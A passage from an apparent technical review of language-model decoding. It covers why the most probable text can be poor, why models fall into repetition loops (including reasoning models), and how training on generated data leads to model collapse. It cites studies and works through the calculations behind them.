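
Their examples show that text can be poor when its probability is either too high or too low. One prompt described the Atlanta Falcons' start to the 2015 football season. A continuation with a log-probability of −74 sensibly compared the team with its 2010 predecessor. A more probable one, at −14, put the team "in the thick of the NFC South race" and then copied out the prompt. The second prompt was a complaint about a company's phone menu. The continuation at −86 was sensible, the one at −23 mostly repeated the prompt, and the one at −229 was a jumble of names and broken words.

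Less than 0.5% of the text randomly sampled from the model lay beyond the turning point, but a decoder that maximises probability searches for such text.

The figure of −58 applies only to this model and this length of text. Even within the study, the range of log-probabilities differed so much between prompts that a cutoff at −58 removed nearly half the samples for some prompts. In a follow-up check, the raters agreed only weakly with one another.

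Zhang and colleagues built a decoder that favoured texts with a high total probability but rejected any beyond the turning point, where the trap begins. It did worse than temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling. Raters also preferred text sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to plain random samples with the same total probability. Total probability is therefore an incomplete guide to quality. A text made of moderately likely tokens can have the same total as one made of near-certain tokens and a few absurd ones.

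### The perplexity of generated text

Holtzman and colleagues compared decoders by having the same version of GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages with passages of up to 200 tokens. They measured each decoder's perplexity, which is lower when the output is more predictable to the model that produced it. Good output should have a perplexity close to that of human text, which was 12.38, rather than as low as possible. They counted a passage as looping if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

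| Source of text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% |
| Pure random sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

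The model gave greedy text a geometric mean probability of 67% per token, compared with 8% for human text. Much of the gap comes from loops, in which each repetition makes the next one more probable. Beam search looped less at larger widths, but largely because it produced shorter texts. At widths of 64 and above, the model stopped immediately after the prompt.

The human perplexity of 12.38 fits the ratings collected by Zhang and colleagues. It equals 2.52 nats per token, or a log-probability of about −75 for 30 tokens. That is close to the −74 of the sensible football example and well below the turning point at −58.

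Pure random sampling has the opposite problem, producing text that is too improbable. The text falls into loops as rarely as human text does, but its perplexity under the model is nearly twice as high, and it is often incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens, whose combined probability the model sets too high.

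If unsuitable tokens have a combined probability of 1% at each step, about 87% of 200-token passages will contain at least one. Yet moving 1% of the probability from suitable tokens to unsuitable ones raises the loss by only 0.01 nats per token. The general reason, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that training pushes models to give real text a high probability much more strongly than it pushes them to give poor text a low one.

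### The empty translation

Beam search only approximates the most probable text, and this approximation could explain its poor results. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, ruled out that explanation for machine translation by finding the most probable translation exactly. Adding a token can only lower a text's probability, so their program could abandon any partial translation already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

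"On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors: Cat Got Your Tongue?" used exact search to find a model's most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8% of them, that translation was the empty string. BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation, fell from 30.3 with a beam width of 10 to 2.1 with exact search. Beam search produced usable output because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences.

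A translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the translation gets longer. If each token has a probability of 0.6, a 20-token translation has a probability of about 0.00004. If the model assigns a probability of 0.0001 to stopping immediately, the empty string is more probable than that translation, even though random sampling would produce it only about once in 10,000 attempts.

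Forbidding very short output did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many were only slightly longer than that. But when they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 on a subset of sentences, compared with 37.0 for beam search. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) later extended exact search from the single best translation to several of the top-ranked ones, to study the model's errors separately from search errors.

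### Typicality, bad data or a bad model?

One explanation is that good writing carries a typical amount of information. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) propose in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* that text seems human when its total surprise is close to the model's entropy. Text becomes hard to follow when it has more surprise than this and dull when it has less.

They tested this on stories and news summaries from several decoders, with five people rating each text. The surprise of human texts and the best-rated generated texts clustered around the model's entropy, but the worst-rated texts were often much less surprising. Texts whose surprise was within one standard deviation of the entropy got significantly higher ratings. This supports the proposal but does not identify the cause, since readers would rate a loop poorly whether they disliked its low information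 or its repetition.

A related idea is that people spread information evenly, avoiding words that are too predictable or too surprising. In *Locally Typical Sampling*, Meister and colleagues found that the surprise of each word in human text tends to be close to the entropy of the model's prediction at that point. They built a sampler that keeps the tokens whose surprise is closest to that entropy. When GPT-2 Large generated stories, the sampler's best version scored 4.15 and the other samplers scored between 4.09 and 4.13, compared with 4.12 for human stories. These differences are too small to provide much evidence about the theory.

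Typicality explains why the most probable text is unusual, but not why it should be empty or broken. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that a tiny amount of bad training data is enough. They imagine a scientific paper with 2^100 equally good abstracts and a training set in which a fraction ε of examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead:

probability of each good abstract = (1 − ε)/2^100

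probability of each bad output = ε/10

Each bad output is more probable than any single good one unless ε, the fraction of examples that are bad, is below about 8 × 10^−30. Even if only one example in a trillion is bad, a perfect model's most probable text will still be bad, though sampling would produce a bad output only once in a trillion attempts. If there were 20 good answers instead of 2^100, up to a third of the examples could be bad before a bad output became the most probable.

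Choosing the most probable text can also avoid random errors. If each word of a 100-word story has a 10% chance of a random misspelling, a typical sample contains about ten misspellings, and only about one sample in 38,000 contains none. The most probable version of each story is still the correctly spelled one, because the probability of a misspelling is spread over many possible errors.

Yoshida and colleagues tested their explanation by searching for the most probable output of a given length. In translation and story writing, the results were nearly always fluent, provided the length allowed a complete sentence. In one case, the empty translation had a log-probability of −7.91, while the most probable 12-token translation, at −9.60, was a good sentence about a bombing in Thailand. High probability therefore does not by itself make text bad, at least when the text is short. Exact search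 requires so much computation that the test was limited to 12 tokens, so it provides little evidence about loops in long passages.

Training data provide more direct evidence. According to Yoshida and colleagues, Ott and colleagues (2018) found that adding training examples whose "translation" merely copied the source made searches for probable output go wrong more often. Zhang and colleagues report that Ott and colleagues also avoided the problem by training on a much smaller, carefully checked dataset.

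The remaining explanation is model error, which Stahlberg and Byrne favour. In their study, a larger and more accurate translation model gave its highest probability to an empty translation for 25.8% of sentences, about half the standard model's rate. This suggests better modelling helps. Researchers could measure how much of the problem is model error by comparing the probability a model gives to empty output with how often empty output occurs in its training data.

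In *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, Riley and Chiang (2022) tested whether the most probable text is poor because tasks are open-ended. They trained translation models on source sentences cut to between 0% and 100% of their length, while keeping the targets whole. Shorter sources allowed more valid answers. As the source got shorter, beam search produced steadily more repetition and more outputs of the wrong length. Random samples from the same models had almost none of these faults.

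They also raised the models' entropy with label smoothing, which trains a model to spread a little probability over all tokens. This had very little effect on either fault, so higher entropy alone does not explain them. The result is still compatible with Yoshida and colleagues' account, which depends on the number of good answers, because label smoothing does not create new good answers.

### What truncation fixes and what it costs

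Top-k and nucleus sampling produce more coherent text than pure sampling because they remove the unreliable tail. In tests by Holtzman and colleagues, nucleus sampling scored 0.97 on a combined measure of quality and diversity, against 0.67 for pure sampling. If the cutoff is too strict, however, truncation behaves like greedy decoding and the text gets stuck in loops again.

Truncation also makes some human text impossible to generate. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Garces Arias and colleagues (2026) that, across five open models, 8% to 18% of the tokens people choose fall outside common cutoffs. If this happened independently at each token, even the 8% rate would exclude about 92% of human 30-token passages. Truncation gives the excluded tokens a probability of zero, so it can improve the output while making the decoder's loss on human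 text infinite.

Cutting off the tail doesn't correct the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and rescaling raises them further. Ding and colleagues used the 2025 model Qwen3-8B to compare the choices of standard samplers with those of human writers on about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The samplers chose the model's top two tokens too often, while people more often chose tokens ranked third to twelfth.

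Their remedy adjusts the probabilities before truncation. It favours tokens that the context makes more likely than usual and penalises tokens that have appeared recently. They report that the adjustment improves diversity and coherence with almost no extra computing time. How strong it should be depends on the task.

### Newer models

The problem also occurs in models larger than GPT-2. Yoshida and colleagues ran exact searches for the most probable responses of several versions of LLaMA, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters. The base model's most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. The rate fell to 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. This drop is unsurprising because their fine-tuning data always contained full answers. But Alpaca's most probable response was sometimes a placeholder for "no output", and Guanaco's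 was often a piece of the prompt.

Preference training changes which probability matters. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) treats a tuned model as an approximation of an earlier model whose probabilities have shifted towards text that people prefer. In the ideal case,

tuned probability ∝ earlier probability × e^(reward/β)

where β controls how far the reward can move the model. Of two answers that the tuned model produces equally often, the one with the higher reward must have had the lower probability before tuning. Ranking a tuned model's answers by the earlier model's probabilities can therefore favour the worse ones.

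High probability is also a poor guide to correct reasoning in instruction-tuned models. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tested versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in subjects such as maths, medicine and logic. The models sampled candidate reasoning steps, and a beam search kept those with the lowest perplexity. Compared with taking a single sample at each step, a beam width of 4 lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral, and barely changed it for Qwen. When a model trained to judge reasoning steps scored the candidates instead, accuracy rose by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

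Dalal and colleagues attribute the losses to choosing the highest of many noisy scores. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the best score among m wrong candidates is inflated by about σ√(2 ln m). A width of 4 produces 16 candidates, and if 15 are wrong, the inflation is about 2.3σ. The search is then likely to favour a wrong step unless the correct one is better by more than that. This differs from the likelihood trap because the candidates are ordinary samples rather than extreme texts, but here too, more searching can make the output worse.

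Maximising probability still works well in translation if the search is limited. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports that beam widths of 3 to 5 typically do considerably better than greedy decoding, and cites 2024 evidence that beam search also suits translation with large language models. Quality declines beyond a certain width.

All these tests of newer models used open models with up to about 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how strong the trap is in the leading models of late 2026. It may be weaker in those models on tasks with one right answer, if training has concentrated their probability on a few good responses. The coin example suggests that the gap should remain wherever many different answers are equally good.

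### Why a lower loss may not remove the trap

A perfect model's most probable text can still be poor, as the examples of the coin and the abstracts show. Such a model already has the lowest possible loss, so more training on the same data cannot fix the problem by lowering the loss.

Training does little to correct an imperfect model's predictions in the contexts that matter here. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) shows that the KL divergence for whole texts is the sum of the divergences at each token, weighted by how often each context occurs in the data. A context that almost never occurs, such as a sentence repeated five times in a row, has almost no weight. Likewise, if a model gives a bad output a probability of one in a trillion, eliminating that output would lower the loss by only about a trillionth of a nat per text.

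Better predictions on human text may not carry over to the model's own text either. *Beyond Maximum-Likelihood Training* (Arora, 2024) found that log-perplexity correlated almost perfectly (0.9997) with the average error per token, but only at 0.40 with the extra error per token that builds up when a model continues its own output. Greedy decoding produced over 70% more errors than expected from the model's accuracy on human text.

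A lower loss can still help when it reflects better use of the prompt. If a translation model gives the right words more probability, full translations become more probable too, and the empty string is less likely to be the most probable output. But the hyperfitting experiments show that greedy text can also improve while the held-out loss gets much worse, so the loss alone is not enough to judge whether a model's most probable text is good.

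## Why do models get stuck repeating themselves?

A language model can get stuck repeating a word, a sentence or a block of reasoning until it reaches its length limit. Text already in the context becomes more probable, so a decoder that picks probable tokens tends to copy it, and each copy makes the next more probable. In Holtzman and colleagues' tests, most passages that GPT-2 generated with greedy decoding ended in such loops. The loops became less of a problem in chatbots but have returned in reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

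### How a loop builds up

Suppose a model has written "I love oranges." and later writes "I love" again. The context now contains an example of what follows those two words, so "oranges" is more probable than it was the first time. If it is the most probable token, greedy decoding picks it, and the context then contains two copies of the sentence, which makes a third more probable than the second was.

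*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect by feeding a model with 750 million parameters sentences repeated up to 100 times. The inputs were 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. After a single repetition, more than 90% of the tokens had a higher probability than at their first appearance, even in the random strings. The probabilities kept rising with further repetitions until they levelled off.

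The higher a sentence's initial probability, the faster that probability rose and the higher it leveled off. Greedy decoding and beam search produce high-probability sentences, so their output is especially prone to loops.

Random sampling can break a loop, but this becomes less likely as the loop continues. If each token of a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.5 of being copied, the chance of repeating the whole sentence is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If the probability per token rises to 0.8, the chance is 11%, and at 0.99 it is 90%.

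*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examined attention in two reasoning models to look for the cause. Attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction, and most of it went to the first few tokens of the context and the most recent ones. Once a loop fills the recent text, the model therefore draws mainly on copies of the same passage. The paper also reports that the entropy of the next-token predictions dropped to nearly zero when a loop began.

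### Measuring repetition

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, measured repetition in a generated passage by counting its four-word sequences:

repetition = 1 − (number of different four-word sequences)/(total number of four-word sequences)

A 100-word passage contains 97 four-word sequences. If the passage repeats one ten-word sentence throughout, only 10 of those sequences are different, and the score is about 0.90. A passage that never repeats a four-word sequence scores zero. The score measures repetition within one text, so it would not detect a model that gives every user the same story.

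Welleck and colleagues also tested the model's next-word predictions on human-written text. Its top-ranked word had appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the words people actually wrote. The model's own earlier mistakes cannot explain this gap, because people wrote all of the preceding text.

Part of the bias towards repetition may come from always taking the top-ranked word, so the gap doesn't prove that the model's probabilities were wrong. Suppose that people continue a passage with a particular recent word 40% of the time and with each of six new words 10% of the time. A perfect model's top prediction would always be the recent word, although people repeat it only 40% of the time.

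### Training against repetition

Welleck and colleagues blamed the training loss, which rewards a high probability for the true next word but pays little attention to which word ranks first or to what happens over a whole generated passage. Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty for giving probability to unwanted words:

loss = −ln p(true word) − α Σ ln(1 − p(unwanted word))

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for an unwanted word is 2.30α when the word's probability is 0.9 and about 0.11α when it is 0.1. In the word-level version, the unwanted words are all those earlier in the context, except the true next word. In the sequence-level version, the model generates a 100-word continuation, and the penalty applies to words in a repeated sequence. The sequence-level version needed only 1,500 updates to an already trained model.

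| Training | Perplexity on human text | Repeated four-word sequences, greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.64 | 44.2% |
| Word-level unlikelihood | 26.91 | 28.3% |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 25.42 | 13.7% |
| Both | 26.72 | 5.8% |
| Human text | – | 0.6% |

The standard model and the one with sequence-level training have almost the same perplexity, but the standard model repeats itself more than three times as much. A developer who compared only their losses would miss this. Crowdworkers chose beam-search text from the model with both penalties over beam-search text from the standard model in 82% of comparisons. They chose it over the standard model's nucleus samples in only 59%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

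The unlikelihood penalty reduced loops but didn't remove their cause. When Xu and colleagues fed repeated sentences to models trained with it, the probability of another copy still rose with each repetition. Their method, DITTO, trains a model on artificial loops, each made by repeating a sentence from the training data until it fills the context. It penalises the model unless each word's probability is a fixed fraction of its probability in the previous copy. If that fraction is one half, a word with a probability of 0.4 in one copy would have a target of 0.2 in the next and about 0.1 in the one after.

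After this training, the probabilities fell with each repetition instead of rising. The share of repeated four-word sequences dropped from 44% to 22%, and perplexity improved slightly, from 25.7 to 24.3. But when Xu and colleagues trained on loops of only 150 tokens, the probability of repeating rose again in longer texts. DITTO's effect may also depend on the set-up, since a later comparison by another group found that it reduced repetition only from 33% to 28%.

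### Repetition in the training data

Li, Lan and colleagues trace repetition loops to the training data in *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023). They sorted the passages in each of five text collections by how often word pairs recurred within a passage, split each collection into six parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text, amplifying the repetition more than tenfold.

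Highly repetitive passages may also differ from others in subject and style, so this correlation could have other causes. Li and colleagues therefore tested the effect of repetition directly with repetition dropout. During training, they randomly hid repeated phrases from the model's attention, so it had to predict the next word without them. On Wikipedia text, the share of repeated four-word sequences in the output fell from 32.6% to 2.1%. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen words lowered it only to 22.7%.

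Repetition dropout made the text far less repetitive but raised perplexity from 22.0 to 28.3, an increase in held-out loss of 0.25 nats per word. Copying from the context is often the right prediction, since an article about a general will keep using the general's name. When Li and colleagues hid earlier mentions of words tied to an article's theme, the model gave the next mention a noticeably lower probability. Hiding repeated grammatical phrases made little difference.

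Li and colleagues argue that the training loss isn't the main cause, because models trained with repetition dropout minimise the same loss and rarely loop. They suggest that earlier remedies worked because they discouraged learning from repeated words, but their evidence for this is mixed. A method by Lin and colleagues (2021), which penalises all the words in the context, cut repetition to 4.4%. When Li and colleagues penalised only the 19% of words that were repeats, repetition fell to 6.9%, but penalising a random 19% also reduced it to 10.9%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on targeting repeats.

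The data and self-reinforcement accounts are compatible. Training on ordinary repetition teaches a model to copy from its context, and greedy decoding can turn that useful habit into a loop. Training data also helps explain why chatbots loop less. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, reduced repeated four-word sequences from 38.5% to 8.9%. Fine-tuning it on instructions built from more repetitive Wikipedia text left the rate at 36.8%. Repetition in Meta's OPT models also fell sharply as model size increased to 6.7 billion parameters, but it was still high at 66 billion.

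### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models train on text that restates facts, checks earlier steps and starts again after a mistake, so they have many more opportunities to loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 60 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. A response counted as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens at least 20 times.

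All the models looped at low temperatures. Many had learned by distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) trains on text generated by a larger one (the teacher). With greedy decoding, the student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping.

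Models usually looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception. They looped more on easy problems than on hard ones because they often found the answer and then got stuck repeating that they would present it.

In one case, the student model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, had to work out the probability that the last of six alphabetised letter pairs contained G. It kept restating that the letters in each pair were in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text off where the final loop began, then had the student and its teacher each continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. By GPT-5's assessment, 34 of the teacher's continuations contained a key insight into the problem, compared with one of the student's.

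Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks designed to provoke loops. They distinguished numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences. Numerical loops occurred in every kind of model, but statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. At a temperature of 0.6, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 produced statement loops on 45% of the tasks, while an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size produced them on less than 1%.

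Statement loops tended to follow an impasse. The model wrote more and more sentences beginning with words such as "Wait" or "But", then restated the same ideas in different words, and only later repeated itself exactly. Numerical loops came from long calculations whose results contained repeating digits.

The reported rates of numerical looping may be too high. Duan and colleagues counted repeated digits as a loop if they ran past 500 tokens, reasoning that no task needed more than 500 digits. But one of their sample tasks asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The answer is exactly 9,999, so a correct response could end in 700 zeros and be counted as a loop.

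### How errors in learning cause loops

Pipis and colleagues studied how loops start using a simple maze adapted from a task by Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024). A path leads from the start to a fork with five branches, only one of which ends at the goal. They trained small models on example walks that, at each step, moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with probability 0.3. Going back is easy to learn, but choosing the right branch is hard because it requires tracing all the connections from the fork to the goal.

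Suppose that a model cannot tell n branches apart. If the walks go back with probability p, the model has to choose a probability q₀ for going back and q₁ to qₙ for the branches. Its expected loss is

loss = −p ln q₀ − (1 − p)(1/n) Σ ln qᵢ

The loss is lowest when q₀ = p and each branch gets (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3 and five branches, going back has probability 0.3 and each branch forward has probability 0.14. Greedy decoding therefore goes back to the start every time, even though the walks in the training data usually went forward. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion.

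The model's loss at the fork is 1.74 nats, compared with 0.61 for a model that has learned the right branch. If such forks are rare, this error barely changes the average loss, but it can leave the model stuck repeating itself for the rest of its response.

The trained models behaved much as this calculation predicts. With greedy decoding, they reached the goal in 5.5% of mazes, whereas choosing a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%. When the branches were shorter, the right choice was easier to learn and the loops almost disappeared.

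Loops also appeared when there was no hard choice to learn. In another version, the example walks picked a branch at random and returned to the start only after reaching a wrong end. The model should have given each branch a probability of 0.2, but it made small errors. When it slightly overrated a branch on one visit to the fork, it usually overrated the same branch on the next. Its top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding tried one branch about 12 times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of mazes.

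Copying its own earlier choices may explain some of the model's repetition, but its errors also persisted without being copied. Its second-ranked branch, which greedy decoding never took, stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits. Similarly, in another AIME attempt, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restarting its calculation and repeating the same mistake.

### Do size and distillation matter?

Pipis and colleagues found that smaller models and distilled students loop more, but Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation. The table shows how often models looped at the lowest temperature in each study.

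| Model | AIME problems, temperature 0 (Pipis and colleagues) | LoopBench, temperature 0.1 (Duan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 92% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | – | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 67% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | – |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | – |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 37% |
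| Qwen3-32B | – | 40% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | – | 23% |

The disagreement about model size is smaller than it sounds, because size probably matters in some families and not in others. In Duan and colleagues' own results, the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 loop less as they get larger, but the Qwen3 models don't. Across families, differences in training can easily outweigh the effect of size.

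Duan and colleagues point out that R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled model, loops less than Qwen3-8B, so distillation doesn't always produce a model that loops a lot. This doesn't contradict the finding that students can loop more than their teachers, because Qwen3-8B is not the distilled model's teacher.

Duan and colleagues also applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared, while Pipis and colleagues did not. On AIME problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped in 49% of responses in Pipis and colleagues' tests but in only 17% in Duan and colleagues'. Differences in temperature and in the definition of a loop may also have contributed to this gap.

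### Is exposure bias to blame?

Exposure bias is the claim that models fail because they train only on real text and never learn to recover from their own mistakes. On this account, a small error creates an unfamiliar context, which leads to a larger error, and eventually the model gets stuck in a loop.

Some of the evidence supports this. Sequence-level unlikelihood training, which uses text the model generated, reduced repetition much more than the word-level version. Pipis and colleagues also found that a repetitive context can make even a strong model repeat itself. When QwQ-32B continued a solution in which its student had already repeated itself several times, all five of its greedy continuations got stuck in the same loop. When it started from an earlier point in the same solution, it corrected the student's mistake every time.

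But a model can get stuck in a loop without accumulated errors. In the maze with the hard choice, the model's probability of going back stayed near 0.3 or drifted down as the loop continued. Greedy decoding kept picking the same wrong move because that move had ranked first from the start.

The probability rose towards 1 only after Pipis and colleagues added looping walks to the training data, about one in 1,000. In this experiment, exposure to loops, not a lack of it, caused the self-reinforcement. DITTO also exposes models to loops but penalises them for continuing, and it has the opposite effect. What a model learns to do after a repetition therefore seems to matter more than whether its training data contained any.

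Xu and colleagues also describe an experiment by He and colleagues (2021), in which models given their own repetitive output recovered and wrote good text. This counts against the idea that errors inevitably build up, but the experiment used random sampling, so it provides little evidence about greedy decoding. Together, these experiments suggest that exposure bias strengthens loops and makes them harder to leave, while other errors can start them.

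### What reduces looping

Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy, and many developers recommend it for their reasoning models. When Duan and colleagues moved from their lowest to their highest settings, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 and also allowing more candidate tokens, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's rate of looping fell from 92% to 19%. Numerical loops were harder to reduce, and in Phi-4-reasoning they rose from 20% to 39%.

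Raising the temperature does not correct what the model has learned. Pipis and colleagues tested this in a version of the hard maze whose example walks sometimes explored wrong branches. At a temperature of 1, the model's walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect model. It reached the goal within the length limit in 72% of mazes, while a perfect model would almost always have reached it. In the maze without a hard choice, where the model's errors were small, its walks were about as long as a perfect model's. The real students also wrote longer responses than their teacher at high temperatures, even after most of the loops had gone. Raising the temperature therefore works well when a model's errors are small, but otherwise the model escapes its loops and still takes much longer than it should to finish.

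A repetition penalty works at the same stage and has a similar weakness. It can suppress necessary repeats, such as names and digits. The high repetition rates on LoopBench also occurred even with a mild penalty.

Another option is to stop a loop before it starts. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise the internal states that precede a statement loop. Across eight models, it detected 64% to 76% of loops before the text began to repeat, often more than 1,000 tokens ahead, but it raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses. If only 4% of responses loop, nearly nine in ten alarms would be false even at the best of these rates. That many false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a closer check, but not if it ends the reasoning early.

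Changing the training data deals with the cause more directly. For the maze without a hard choice, Pipis and colleagues retrained the model on walks that slightly favoured untried branches. With greedy decoding, the model then never repeated a branch and reached the goal every time. They suggest a similar approach for distillation, such as adding hints at the steps that are hardest for the student model to predict. Nobody has yet shown that this works for full-sized reasoning models, where it is much harder to tell a useful second check from the start of a loop.

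## What happens when a model is trained on its own outputs?

A model trained on text or images that an earlier model generated tends to produce less varied outputs. The generated data are usually less varied than the original data, so training loss can fall from one generation of models to the next while the models get worse at predicting the original data. Researchers call this decline model collapse, although they define the term in several ways. Developers may train on generated data deliberately, because they need more data than people have written, or accidentally, because they collect web pages that contain model outputs.

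### Fit, sample, refit

A developer fits a model to real data, samples a new dataset from it, fits a second model to that dataset, and then repeats the process with the second model. In the simplest version, each later model trains only on the output of the model before it.

*SIGMA* (2026) compares two ways of repeatedly training a model on its own outputs. If every generation starts from the same base model, errors can pass between generations only through the data. If each generation continues training the previous model, errors also build up in the parameters. *SIGMA* says continued training matches real practice, but Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues wrote in *Position* (2025) that they knew of no leading model trained that way. Continued training can still damage a model. *Collapse of Self-trained Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2 consistently collapsed into repetitive sequences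 after extended training on its own outputs. How soon it collapsed depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) attributes model collapse to three kinds of error that accumulate as each model trains on an earlier model's outputs. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) uses the same three. The 2024 paper considers finite sampling the main one. Any dataset of limited size differs by chance from the distribution it came from, and is most likely to miss rare cases.

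A model may also have limited expressiveness, meaning that no setting of its parameters can match the data. Suppose the data form two equal clusters, centred on −4 and 4, each with a variance of 1, but the model is a single bell curve. The best fit has a mean of 0 and a variance of 17. About 19% of its samples fall between −1 and 1, where only about 0.1% of the real data lie. If nothing else went wrong, this error would occur only once, because later models would be trained on samples from a bell curve, which another bell curve can fit exactly.

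The remaining kind, imperfect learning, comes from the training procedure, for example from a bias in how gradient descent searches for good parameters. It would persist even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

The decoding rule can narrow the data too. Suppose people follow a phrase with one word 60% of the time and with another 40% of the time. Each model generates unlimited text at a temperature of 0.7, and the next model learns the resulting probabilities perfectly. After five rounds, the more common word has a probability of 92%. The loss on the generated data falls from 0.67 nats to 0.28, while the loss on human text rises from 0.67 to 1.05. None of the three errors contributes to this, because the data are unlimited and the learning is perfect.

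### How rare events disappear

Suppose a certain event occurs in 1 document in 1,000, and each generation trains on 1,000 documents. The chance that the event is missing from the first dataset is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 = 0.368

or about 37%. A model that learns only the frequencies it observes would then give the event a probability of zero. The event could never come back, because neither this model nor any of its successors would generate it.

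An event that survives the first round can still vanish later. The overall chance that it has vanished is about 53% after two rounds and 84% after ten. Sampling is not biased against the event, so its average probability over many runs stays at 1 in 1,000. Chance removes some rare events and makes others more common. In the 16% of runs where this event survives ten rounds, it is on average about six times as common as it was at the start.

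If the loop continues for long enough, only one outcome is left. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this total collapse. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, they prove that it always happens to a simple model that predicts the next token by counting what followed each context, if each generation trains only on its predecessor's samples. The chance that a particular token is the one left equals its original probability, so the remaining token is usually a common one.

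They also calculate how fast variety disappears. Let V be the probability that two tokens drawn independently from the model are different. If each generation trains on n samples, the average value of V after m generations is

V after m generations = (1 − 1/n)^m × V at the start

With 1,000 samples, V halves in about 693 generations. Schaeffer and colleagues argue from a similar model that the time to total collapse grows in proportion to dataset size. A modern corpus has trillions of tokens, so nobody would train enough generations to see total collapse.

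That argument works less well for rare contexts. In Seddik and colleagues' model, n is the number of times a particular context appears, which can be small even in a huge corpus. For a phrase that appears ten times, V halves in fewer than seven generations. Real language models should be more robust because they also learn from similar phrases and normally give every token a nonzero probability. But a sampler that cuts off improbable tokens can still keep a rare token out of the next dataset.

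If a model's probability for the 1-in-1,000 event fell to one in a million, its average loss on the original data would rise by only about 0.006 nats per document.

### Falling loss in a bell curve

A clear demonstration of training loss falling while a model gets worse uses a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which has only a mean and a variance to learn. Each new generation is a Gaussian with the mean and variance of n samples drawn from the previous one.

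The variance estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, yet the variance usually shrinks over many generations. The reason is that the errors multiply. If one estimate is 10% too high and the next is 10% too low, the result is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the original. In general, the new variance equals the old one times (1 + e), where the error e has a mean of zero and a variance of 2/(n − 1). For small errors,

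ln(1 + e) ≈ e − e²/2

average change in log-variance ≈ 0 − ½ × 2/(n − 1) = −1/(n − 1)

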